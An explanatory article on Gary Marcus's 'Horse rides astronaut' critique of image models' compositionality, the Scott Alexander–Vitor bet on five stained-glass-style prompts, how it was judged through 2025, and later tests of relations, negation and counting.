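# Gary Marcus's "Horse rides astronaut" and the bet on image models' compositionality

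## What did Marcus argue in "Horse rides astronaut"?

In late May 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Horse rides astronaut*, a Substack post, that the newest AI image generators did not understand the sentences people typed into them. Google's Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but every published attempt to make it draw a horse riding an astronaut failed. Marcus took this as a sign that the system was matching keywords without understanding how a sentence's structure determines its meaning. Days later, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that such failures would soon disappear, and bet on it with a reader. Marcus had by then spent about two decades pressing researchers on whether neural networks, which learn from examples, can learn how the parts of a sentence combine.

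### How the models turned words into pictures

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The systems of 2022 had two main parts. A text encoder turned the prompt into lists of numbers. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, then turned random noise into a picture step by step, guided by those numbers. If the numbers did not record who was riding whom, the diffusion model had little other information about that.

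OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022, as Jeremy Kahn reported in *Move over, Photoshop* (2022). At first only a small group of trusted users could try it; the beta followed in July, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues described the system in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. One network converted the caption into a CLIP image embedding, a list of numbers representing what the picture should contain. A second network generated a 64-by-64-pixel picture from that embedding, and two more enlarged it to 1024 by 1024.

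The CLIP embedding lost some information. Given "a red cube on top of a blue cube", DALL-E 2 mixed up the colours more than GLIDE, a comparable OpenAI model without the CLIP step. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a CLIP embedding does not record which attributes belong to which objects. They had kept a direct route from the caption to the network that generated the image, partly hoping to fix this, but found that it helped little.

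The error with the cubes is a failure of binding, which is the attaching of each property or role to the right object. Binding is one ingredient of compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) entry sets out the traditional view that an expression's structure and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" use the same words in different structures, so anyone who works out meaning compositionally will tell them apart, even if they have never heard of a man biting a dog.

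Google's Imagen followed on 23 May 2022, when Saharia, Chan and colleagues released *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022). Its text encoder was T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), trained only on text. The network that drew the pictures had access to T5's full word-by-word output. The main finding was that enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures, and their fit to the prompt, more than enlarging the drawing network did. Google Research advertised a "deep level of language understanding" in the headline of its *Imagen* page. Google released neither the code nor a public demo.

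That headline was the post's main target. DALL-E 2 came in as supporting evidence, because Marcus and two colleagues had already tested it.

### The fourteen prompts

Marcus had written up that test with the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022). They gave the system fourteen prompts aimed at what they guessed were its weak spots, and looked at ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one image that was fully right, but no prompt produced ten.

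The easiest prompt was for a couple in evening dress caught in a downpour with no umbrellas, and six of its ten images were correct. "A pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring" produced one image with seven pieces, though they could hardly have come from one pear. Results were worse for prompts that described relations among several things. No image correctly showed a red ball on a blue pyramid behind a car above a toaster. Another prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding two ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. All ten images had a donkey, a cat, a rope and something with many legs, but none got more than one of the stated relations right. When the prompt was Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington did chin-ups, every image showed two men, but only two images included Lincoln and none showed chin-ups.

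DALL-E 2 usually included the requested objects but often failed to show the relations between them, and Marcus and colleagues singled out compositionality as "particularly problematic". They also called the visual quality stunning. They argued that an artist who will pick one image out of ten can reasonably judge the system by its best image, while safety-critical work requires far more reliability. DALL-E 2 produced at least one correct image for five of the fourteen prompts, but it didn't get all ten images right for any of them. Because the prompts were chosen to be hard, neither figure estimates how often DALL-E 2 failed its ordinary users.

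### The reversed prompt and the replies

Marcus had no such access to Imagen, so he worked from what Google had published. The horse riding an astronaut was Google's own prompt. It came from DrawBench, a test Saharia and colleagues had built with 200 prompts in eleven categories, and was an example of the "Conflicting" category, for unlikely interactions between objects. (Another category reused prompts from Marcus and colleagues, including the pear.) An appendix shows Imagen's attempts beside DALL-E 2's, and Saharia and colleagues concede in the caption that both systems had trouble with the category. Since nobody disputed that Imagen failed, the disagreement was about why.

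Marcus opens the post with a lesson from psychology about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues from its master about when to stop stamping. An image model might likewise produce a good picture of an astronaut on a horse without understanding the prompt. Reversing the prompt is a way to check, because it keeps the same words and changes only the structure.

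When Marcus made the point on Twitter on 25 May, several researchers offered explanations that mostly didn't fault Imagen's command of language. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, partly conceded the point and joked that Imagen might have had the wrong training set. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, suggested that Imagen hadn't produced the requested image because it had acquired some common sense. Gašper Beguš of Berkeley wondered whether the model had learned which arrangements of things tend to occur in the world. Someone else suspected that the labels on the training images were the problem.

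Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, then produced an image of a horse riding an astronaut. Posting as bneyshabur (2022), he showed one image made with "A horse riding on back of an astronaut" and another made with "A horse riding on shoulders of an astronaut". Almost all images made with the second wording were correct. He guessed that "shoulders" contains more of a hint, whereas people often speak of being "on the back of" a horse. He granted that needing to rephrase was "not ideal" but asked critics to acknowledge the progress.

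Marcus drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that if Imagen could draw the scene when someone worded the request in the right way, then the problem was not its drawing ability, the strangeness of the scene, or the training set. In his view, Imagen had failed to connect language to image, which is where a deep understanding of language ought to be. He wrote that the failure "can only have one explanation", namely that the system did not know what the plain sentence meant. In a later post, *It's like déjà vu all over again*, he again argued that the model could draw the scene but did not know that the phrase was a request for it.

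Marcus's more damaging point was that if Imagen did not understand "a horse riding an astronaut", its success with "an astronaut riding a horse" proves very little. A system that ignored word order and drew the most usual scene containing an astronaut, a horse and some riding would still get that prompt right. Marcus distinguished between whether a skilled user can get a given picture out of the system and whether the system understands language deeply. The first may be possible, and artists will care whether it is. But if one sensible wording works and an equally sensible one fails, Marcus thought, the system almost certainly does not understand language deeply.

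### Strings and trees

Marcus also thought the systems' design gave reason to expect such failures. Linguists represent a sentence as a tree whose branches show which words go together. In "a horse riding an astronaut", "a horse" is the subject and "riding an astronaut" is a phrase with its own verb and object. DALL-E 2 and Imagen took in the prompt as a string of words and had no step for recovering a tree from it. Marcus thought it wishful to expect such a design to be fully sensitive to syntax, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to build a system that derives the meaning of wholes from their parts and their syntax.

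This is the weakest part of the argument as it stands. The absence of a step that builds trees does not show that the network has failed to pick up the same information in some other form. T5's numbers for each word depend on the words around it, so "horse" before "riding" need not come out the same as "horse" after it. Marcus also saw no principled reason to think Imagen relevantly different from DALL-E 2. But when Saharia and colleagues trained otherwise matched models with T5-XXL and with CLIP as the encoder, human raters judged that T5-XXL's pictures fitted the prompts better in all eleven DrawBench categories, the conflicting one included. Both encoders read strings. One of them evidently got more out of the string, if not enough to put the horse on top. (Later models manage it: an image made with ChatGPT Images 2.0, which Simon Willison (2026) reposted, has a horse riding an astronaut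 who is riding a pelican on a bicycle.)

Marcus acknowledged that his evidence was thin. Google had not let him try Imagen, so he relied on examples in the paper and from people with access. He called the analysis "science from the tea leaves" and said it might be wrong. He doubted that it was, partly because of two further examples. The first was another reversed-expectation prompt in the Google paper, evidently "A panda making latte art", the only other one it illustrates from that category. This example is weak because Saharia and colleagues report that Imagen often got some of the pandas right. The second is stronger because nobody has strong expectations about coloured blocks, so the failure is hard to blame on common sense. The DeWeese lab at Berkeley had asked someone on the Imagen team for an image of a red cone on a grey cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. The red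 cone and the green cube appeared, but the grey cube did not, and the cone sat on a blue cube where the cylinder should have been.

### Does the rewording rule out learned expectations?

Marcus said that Neyshabur's success disproved all of the critics' explanations. It is evidence against some of them. If Imagen's common sense had prevented it from drawing an absurd scene, rewording the prompt should not have helped. Beguš's suggestion is harder to dismiss, as a small calculation shows.

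The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose training leaves a model with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the horse being on top in any picture where a horse or an astronaut rides the other. The prompt's wording then multiplies the odds of the horse being on top. If "a horse riding an astronaut" multiplies them by 50, they are still 20 to 1 against. If "on shoulders of" multiplies them by 5,000, they become 5 to 1 in favour. If the model draws scenes in proportion to these odds, it gets about one image in 21 right with the plain wording, and four attempts in a row all fail about 82% of the time. With the better wording, it gets five images in six right. The odds from training are the same in both cases, and the results are close to what Marcus and Neyshabur reported.

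So the rewording doesn't rule out learned expectations as a cause, but it doesn't support the claim of deep understanding either. Anyone who knows English can tell from "a horse riding an astronaut" that the horse is on top, however rare the scene. In the calculation, word order has some effect but far too little, which was Marcus's complaint. He also made the stronger suggestion that the system was doing something like keyword matching. In that case word order would have almost no effect, with a ratio near 1 to 1. Four failed pictures can't distinguish that from a ratio of 50 to 1, since a model of either kind would probably fail all four.

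Later experiments on other models give some support to both sides. In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering and Pavlick (2023) studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training captions are public. They counted how often about 769 combinations of subject, verb and object occurred in those captions. They then generated one image per combination and had five people rate how well each image fit its prompt. When the reverse order, with the subject and object swapped, never occurred in the captions, the rating rose by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every tenfold increase in a combination's frequency. Familiar scenes thus fit their prompts better, as Beguš's idea would predict.

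Lovering and Pavlick also expected that a common scene would make its unseen reverse harder to draw, so that many astronauts on horses would hurt pictures of a horse on an astronaut. They found no significant effect for combinations absent from the captions. Instead, pictures were worse the more often the subject of the prompt had appeared elsewhere as the thing acted upon. On this evidence, "ball chasing a dog" fails largely because balls are seldom the ones acting. A common reverse did make pictures much worse, but only when the requested order was more common than the reverse.

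Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attribute the failure more to the competing scene. They tested five models on ten actions in both directions, including the horse and astronaut, and used an automatic scorer to compare each image with the prompt and with its reverse. For prompts in the rare direction, DALL-E 3's images scored 68.9 for the requested scene and 84.9 for the opposite one. They also found that models that failed at "mouse chasing cat" could draw "mouse chasing boy". Both scenes are rare, but only the first has a familiar reverse. This difference is hard to explain if the models simply cannot use word order.

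They then gave SDXL, one of the five, extra training on images of scenes like "mouse chasing boy", without changing its design. This weakened the model's tendency to draw the wrong scene, whose score dropped from 79.7 to 65.8, but did little to make it draw the scene in the prompt, whose score rose only from 56.6 to 57.9.

The calculation suggests a cleaner test, using a pair where neither direction is strange. In one such test, described in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis (2024)*, DALL-E 3 drew "a dog chasing a cat" correctly in 21 of 30 images. It did far worse with "a cat chasing a dog", which is less common but much less strange than a horse riding an astronaut. Some of the failures reversed the roles. Others showed no chase at all, which an expectation about who usually chases whom does not explain.

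## What was the bet, and when was it won?

While Marcus was arguing about the horse and the astronaut, Scott Alexander was using a friend's access to DALL-E 2 to design a twelve-part stained-glass window on the virtues of rationality. *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows* (2022) describes his attempt. The panel for scholarship was to show Alexandra Elbakyan, who founded Sci-Hub, a pirate library of scientific papers, in a library with Sci-Hub's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. DALL-E 2 drew a library with a window in it and a woman who looked like a Goth. None of the first pictures included the key.

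Alexander thought that each object in a prompt pulled the others towards the scenes where it usually appears. When he included the astronomer Tycho Brahe's pet moose in a prompt, Brahe began to look like Santa Claus. When he changed the moose to a reindeer, Brahe wore a red and white cap. Beguš had suggested something similar about Imagen, that it had learned which things tend to occur together. From this, Alexander guessed that "a slightly better language model would solve most of" these problems, and he expected them to go away with a few months of research.

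A reader who commented under the name Vitor called this naive. Vitor wrote that DALL-E 2's main problem was that it could not handle meaning when that required an internal model of the world. Language models had the same weakness and did well only when the request was vague, as with a poem. Vitor thought that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", an informal term for a problem that can't be solved without solving artificial intelligence as a whole. If Vitor was right, Alexander would not get his raven until something like a general human-level intelligence existed. Vitor offered to bet on this.

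### Why Alexander took the bet

Alexander gave his reasons on 7 June 2022 in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, drawing on the track record of earlier complaints. In January 2020 Marcus published a list of easy prompts that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 got wrong, and later that year he co-wrote a similar article about its successor, GPT-3. Alexander tried the exact same prompts on the newest version of GPT-3.

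GPT-2 had given five as the total of two trophies plus one more, while the new model gave three. For someone who grew up in Mykonos, GPT-2 had given Creole as their fluent language, and the new model gave Greek. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, Alexander counted five to seven as fixed, depending on how strictly they were judged. He then scored the newer version of GPT-3 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original had failed. In the original's answer to one of these, a person died after drinking cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it; in the newer version's answer, the person lived. Alexander also tried a similar example for each prompt, in case OpenAI had added answers to Marcus's prompts by hand, and concluded that it had not.

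Extrapolating from this, he expected that in a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger, "otherwise basically no different", and able to solve all of these problems.

The evidence is suggestive but weak, because Alexander graded the answers himself and the model got some of them right only after he reworded the prompt. Asked to continue a story about keys left in a pub, the model put them in a purse. It gave the right place only after Alexander rephrased the story as a question. Neyshabur had reworded a prompt for Imagen in much the same way, and Marcus had counted the need for rewording against the system.

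Alexander wrote that GPT might still be at least one scientific revolution away from true intelligence, as Marcus claimed, but that the listed failures didn't show it. Fixing one silly habit in the 1960s chatbot ELIZA would not give it anything like human intelligence. This also limits Alexander's own argument, because past fixes are a good reason to expect the next published failures to be fixed, but a weaker reason to expect the same of failures nobody has written down yet.

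### The terms

Alexander first offered $100 on the raven scene alone. Vitor wanted three out of five prompts of similar complexity, in different domains and with the concepts stacked in different ways. Alexander then proposed these five:

1. **Raven:** a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. **Cat:** an oil painting of a man in a factory, looking at a cat that wears a top hat.
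3. **Llama:** digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama, which has a bell on its tail.
4. **Fox:** a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick.
5. **Farmer:** pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball.

(The originals are less explicit. "Looking at a cat wearing a top hat" can, with some effort, put the hat on the man.)

On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image generator that either bettor could access, and they would make ten images per prompt. A prompt would pass if at least one of its ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". Alexander would win if three prompts passed. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for essays on AI and for defending the scaling hypothesis, would settle any disagreement.

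The stake was $100, according to both the comment thread where they settled the terms and Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate AI models' output, later wrote that Alexander stood to win $3,000, which seems to be a mistake.

### What the best-of-ten rule measures

The bet used the standard that Marcus and colleagues had thought reasonable for an artist, who can keep the best of ten images. That standard is much easier to meet than it may sound.

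Suppose each image has a 10% chance of being wholly correct, independently of the others. All ten images for a prompt then fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, so the prompt passes about 65% of the time. The chance that at least three of the five prompts pass is

10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ ≈ 0.77.

So a model that gets nine images in ten wrong would win the bet about 77% of the time. A model that gets about one image in fifteen right would have an even chance of winning. If the rule had required all ten images to be right, a model would have needed about 93% accuracy per image for an even chance on a single prompt.

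But the words "in every particular" made the bet harder to win. The raven prompt includes about five details: the style, the woman, the library, the raven's perch and the key. A model that gets each detail right 63% of the time, independently, gets all five right in only about 10% of its images. The bet also counted errors that have little to do with compositionality. An image failed if the key was in the woman's hand, which is a binding error, but it also failed if the oil painting looked like digital art.

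### The first claim of victory

Alexander claimed the money in September 2022, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had persuaded people with access to newer models to run his prompts. By his count, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, an open model released that August, passed none of the five. Parti, a second Google model, passed two and got a third right in its eleventh image, but the limit was ten. Imagen passed the cat, the llama and the farmer. Since Google had announced Imagen in May, Alexander thought it had probably been good enough before he made the bet.

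Because Imagen would not generate images of people, Alexander replaced every human in the prompts with a robot. He asked for some leniency on the farmer because the robot was a "not-in-the-original-bet demand". In 2025, however, Alexander wrote that "we agreed that robots could stand in for humans". Vitor replied that they had never agreed to it, and the original terms do not mention robots.

Marcus objected that Google had snookered Alexander. In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander answered that he had begged for someone to run the prompts, that a Google employee had run them exactly as he asked, and that any fault was his own. He had received ten images per prompt and published four, which he said were representative. He conceded Marcus's point that five examples can give little certainty.

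Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, then had his raters look at the pictures. He had no role in the bet as written, but Alexander came to accept his verdict. Surge AI first showed people the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox, and nobody recognised a farmer or a cathedral. They placed the llama's bell around its neck or on its snout, placed the raven on the robot's head, and took the key for a cane or an umbrella. Hiding the prompts was a clever check, because someone who knows that the fox should be wearing lipstick may be inclined to see some.

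Ten raters then judged each image against its prompt. Nine accepted the best cat picture, and the tenth thought it didn't look like an oil painting or a factory. The raters split five to five on the best llama picture because the object near the tail could have been a bell or a globe, and the robot might have been holding it. The other three prompts failed. Surge AI acknowledged that a sharper copy of the fox picture might have shown lipstick, but its raters also thought the style was wrong.

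A further comparison counted against the claim that Imagen had made a leap. Twenty raters saw pictures from Imagen and DALL-E 2 side by side, without knowing which model had made which. They preferred DALL-E 2's for the fox and, slightly, for the farmer, which was one of the three prompts on which Alexander had based his win.

Alexander retracted his claim in *Open Thread 245*, writing that most of the people surveyed thought one or two prompts matched, and apologised to "Vitor and others". He added the retraction to his blog's *Mistakes* page on 8 October 2022.

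### January 2024

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would meet the bet's terms in 2023 to Chen's satisfaction. The 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%, and traders on Manifold, a prediction market, put it at 62%.

In January 2024 Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that neither model had met the bet's terms. The new test used ten images per prompt from each model and five raters. Midjourney got none of its 50 images right, and several of them merged the man and the cat into one creature. DALL-E 3, OpenAI's successor to DALL-E 2, passed two of the five prompts, with nine of ten images correct for the cat and two of ten for the farmer. It had no correct image for the raven, the llama or the fox.

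That makes 11 correct images out of 50, or 22%. If every image had the same 22% chance of being correct, DALL-E 3 would have won about 99% of the time under the best-of-ten rule. It lost because nine of the eleven correct images came from the cat prompt. The bet required success on three different prompts so that one easy scene couldn't decide it, which is presumably why Vitor had asked for that condition.

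The fox prompt came very close to being Alexander's third success, but no single image showed the astronaut holding a fox that clearly wore lipstick. In one image, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In another, the astronaut was holding the fox, but the red at its mouth was hard to make out. Surge AI showed these two images to people who had not seen the prompt. They described the first as a fox floating in front of or next to an astronaut. In the second, one person saw a cherry popping out of the fox's mouth and another saw its tongue.

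Alexander later recounted that many people who had followed the markets were furious with Chen. Alexander himself reported in *Open Thread 311* that the models were "not quite there". Chen still expected Alexander to win by 2025.

### The verdict

A model may have met the threshold before the end of 2024. One reader claimed that a version of Google's Imagen had done so in September, but did not post the pictures publicly. In December a contributor to the forum LessWrong tried Imagen 3, with at most four images per prompt, and scored it 4/5, failing it only on the raven. In 2025 Alexander reviewed what seem to be the same pictures and gave them 3/5 because he could find no lipstick on the fox, but that still met the threshold. He tried to reach Chen to confirm the result, got no answer, and let the bet run to its deadline.

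GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that generates pictures as well as text, produced the images that settled the bet. Alexander says it was released in May 2025, but OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) is dated 25 March. A reader made the pictures on 1 June, the date set in the bet's terms. Alexander scored them 5/5 and announced the result on 8 July.

Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won", and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. People tend to discount the colour of the light when they judge an object's colour, an effect called colour constancy. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but disputed what the win meant.

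GPT-4o did far better than the rule required, since according to Alexander each of the five pictures was a first attempt. A model that was right half the time would get all five right on the first try only about 3% of the time, so GPT-4o was probably right more than half the time on these prompts.

| When | Model | Scored by | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Farmer | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
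| Sept 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3/5 |
| Autumn 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | no | yes | split | no | no | 1/5 |
| Jan 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2/5 |
| Jan 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0/5 |
| Dec 2024 | Imagen 3 | LessWrong contributor | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4/5 |
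| Dec 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander, in 2025 | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3/5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander; Gwern agreed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5/5 |

How strict the judges were mattered a good deal in 2022. Alexander and Surge AI looked at the same Imagen pictures, but their counts of successful prompts differed by two. Alexander reached three only by being generous about whether the bell was "on" the tail and whether a figure was a farmer when the only evidence was a little hat. If he had rejected the bell alone, he would have counted two.

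The colour of the basketball caused more argument than it deserved. Surge AI's raters found the ball too orange in most of Imagen's pictures, but those pictures would have failed anyway because they lacked a farmer and a cathedral. With DALL-E 3, the colour was the main reason just two farmer pictures passed, though the bet required only one.

By June 2025, GPT-4o was good enough to win the bet even under stricter judging. A judge who called its ball orange would still have given it 4/5. Some of Alexander's readers also complained that the lines in the stained-glass picture of the raven did not join up like the metal strips in a real window. A judge who failed that picture too would have given GPT-4o 3/5, still enough to win. Alexander came to agree that the judges had been right to dismiss the earlier models, because he thought those models had got some prompts right by coincidence.

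## Can image models now draw unusual scenes in general?

The day after Alexander's announcement, Marcus replied in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won the bet and called GPT-4o "markedly better than DALL-E 2". But Alexander had described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", and Marcus denied that five published prompts could show that. Later tests mostly support Marcus on counting, negation and labelling parts. The newest models seem much better at reversed scenes, such as the horse riding the astronaut, but the evidence is a handful of single pictures.

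Marcus wrote that he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was stupid. He argued that generative models can memorise anything, and that a company can fix any known problem by producing extra training data, without solving the general one. The five prompts had been public for three years, so GPT-4o's training data might have included them or material made to fit them, a problem known as contamination. Marcus also thought the sample was far too small. Citing the psychologist John R. Anderson, he pointed out that different mechanisms can produce the same answer, so a few correct pictures are weak evidence of how a model made them. He called it a textbook fallacy to infer mastery of a whole skill from success on part of it.

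He then gave GPT-4o his own prompt for a picture of a stage with five figures, from left to right: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture the man had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

Four straight failures are weaker evidence against the model than they sound. The prompt has about seven unusual requirements, counting the order of the figures. A model that met each of them 80% of the time, independently, would get all seven right in only 21% of its pictures and would fail four times in a row about 39% of the time. The kind of error is more informative than the number of failures. The mistakes Marcus listed for the first picture all concern the number of parts on a body or a machine, whereas Imagen's mistake with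 the horse and the astronaut was about who carries whom.

Marcus found half a dozen failures in under an hour. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in large language models, and asked Alexander whether he wanted another bet. As worded, the prediction favors Marcus, much as the best-of-ten rule favored Alexander. Even if a model gets 98% of hard prompts right, someone who tries a new one every minute for an hour has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) of finding at least one failure.

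Alexander himself had published a counterexample, which Marcus did not mention. He had asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper whose headline announced that he had won the bet. A raven with a key in its mouth was to sit on the fox's shoulder. GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right, and some readers noticed that the raven was sitting on a shoulder that wasn't part of the fox's body. Alexander compared the model to a person who hears a long prompt once and tries to keep it in working memory. He admitted that he couldn't prove this, and that the model has access to the prompt the whole time. He expected the problem to go away once models could plan by drawing part of a picture and checking the prompt before continuing.

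Marcus also mentioned that AI systems still did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, some of which test compositionality. Scores have risen sharply since then, but solving the puzzles does not involve drawing pictures from descriptions, so the scores are weak evidence about image models.

### From DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3

Psychologists began to measure the problem within months of the bet. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, combined 15 basic relations, such as "on", "under" and "helping", at random with everyday objects, people and animals. DALL-E 2 produced 18 images for each of 75 prompts, and 169 people picked out the images that matched, which were 22% on average. Familiar scenes matched far more often than strange ones, with 87% for a child touching a bowl and 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 could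 draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded, as Marcus had about the horse, that the success probably came from training images that included many spoons in cups.

*DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes* (Leivada, Murphy and Marcus, 2022) tested eight features of grammar, including passives, word order, negation and ellipsis (leaving out words that a listener can fill in). DALL-E 2 did poorly on all eight. It could draw a man drinking water, but when the prompt added a woman drinking orange juice, both people had orange juice in every image. When a prompt asked for a woman "without a handbag", it drew her with one. Leivada and colleagues looked for types of error and did not try to estimate how common each one was.

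DALL-E 3 was clearly better than DALL-E 2 at relations but remained poor at exact numbers. In *Relations, Negations, and Numbers* (Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman, 2024), its average match for physical relations was 45%, compared with 16.9% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts. Its match for numbers was about 75% for prompts specifying one object and about 9% for prompts specifying six.

In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) then tested whether the improvement extended to unusual scenes. They swapped the subject and object in 30 prompts, so that, for example, a rabbit chased a tiger, and raters accepted significantly fewer of the resulting images. The drop was large for "on", "in" and "chasing" but small for "near" and "touching", where the swap doesn't change the meaning. Results were also poor for most prompts that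 combined two relations.

Fu and colleagues blamed the rarity of the reversed scenes in the training data, but their own check offers only weak support for this explanation. They used GPT-3 to estimate how probable each prompt was as English text, and the correlation with the raters' agreement was only 0.09. Conwell and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.43, using the frequency of each prompt's phrases in Google Books, though they had just 35 prompts.

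Compositionality is also several skills that improve at different speeds. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models, all versions of Flux or Stable Diffusion, on 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure, and people judged the images. Four of the five models attached colours to the right objects at least 93% of the time. On prompts that reversed a normal relation, as "horse rides astronaut" does, the best model succeeded twice in 30 attempts (6.67%). All five scored zero on counting.

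### Retests in 2025

Marcus tried the original prompt on Google's Imagen 4 in *Image generation*, about two weeks before Alexander announced the win. None of the four images showed a horse riding an astronaut. Imagen 4 came close on the DeWeese lab's coloured blocks but got them wrong again. OpenAI's o3 did better on some of the 2022 examples but could not draw a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch showing 3:20 on her right.

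Imagen 4's failure to draw a horse riding an astronaut is evidence against the contamination objection. The prompt was notorious by then, as Marcus himself noted. If companies were fixing published failures one at a time, Google had had three years to fix this one. OpenAI may have behaved differently.

Changing the words while keeping the structure is a better check. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT's free image generator, which was probably GPT-4o. It correctly drew a horse riding a cowboy and a new arrangement of coloured blocks. GPT-4o also got it right when Marcus asked for a nightclub scene with a red basketball on a scientist's blue frisbee. In a comment on Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025), Kenny Easwaran reported that ChatGPT and Gemini got it right when he asked for a photograph of a cake eating a cat,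 while Midjourney drew a cat eating a cake.

A model could not have produced these pictures by memorising answers to the old prompts. A company could still have trained its model on many reversed scenes of other kinds, but if that makes the model good at drawing reversals it has never seen, it is hard to say how this differs from learning the skill. The main weakness of the evidence is that each example is a single scene chosen by whoever tried it.

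Ernest Davis, who had tested DALL-E 2 with Marcus in 2022, ran a more orderly comparison on the same day as Alexander's announcement. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) repeated 17 prompts, mostly about strange or missing parts. ChatGPT had three tries at each, and Davis explained the mistakes after each wrong picture. In November 2024, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3 to draw, it had failed on 11 of the 17. GPT-4o failed on four of those. It succeeded in drawing a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge, which the earlier system had got wrong in all three tries. Davis called ChatGPT "very substantially improved", and found that even its wrong pictures were mostly much closer to what he had asked for.

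(In their own account of the November test, Marcus and Davis had counted 13 failures out of 17. The improvement is large on either count.)

One of the four remaining failures was on a prompt for a white bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o left the front wheel on at first, and the chain was still wrong after two rounds of correction. Such a short request requires little working memory, so Alexander's explanation can't account for all the failures. Contamination could explain part of the improvement, since the prompts dated from 2022. Davis added one new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned, and GPT-4o failed it, but one prompt is too few to show that the model did worse on unpublished prompts.

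### Negation and counting in 2026

The largest tests of 2026 concern negation and counting, and they mostly leave out the strongest models. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,800 prompts for eleven open models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. They compared requests such as "a red cup" with "a non-red cup", and used automatic detectors to check both the cup's presence and its colour, so a picture with no cup would fail. Nine of the eleven models did worse with a single prohibition than with a single requirement. Accuracy on colour prompts fell from 85.0% to 31.3%.

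A model that ignored the colour word would do better than that. If it drew the object correctly 85% of the time and chose one of the test's ten colours at random, it would avoid the forbidden colour in nine-tenths of those pictures and pass about 77% of the time. Evidently the word "red" makes the cup red whether or not "non-" stands in front of it, which is close to the keyword matching that Marcus suspected in 2022. But negation made hardly any difference for statements about whether two objects were near each other or far apart, with 45.8% correct for requirements and 43.2% for prohibitions.

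When a prompt contained two requirements and two prohibitions, no model got more than 8.4% of its pictures right. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of such research, likewise report that models that do well on negation, counting or spatial relations alone fail badly when a prompt combines them. They take this as a sign that the skills interfere with one another. Interference might be the cause, and Alexander's working-memory idea would also predict such failures. But a model with no interference that got each of four statements right 54% of the time would still get all four right in only about 8.5% of its pictures.

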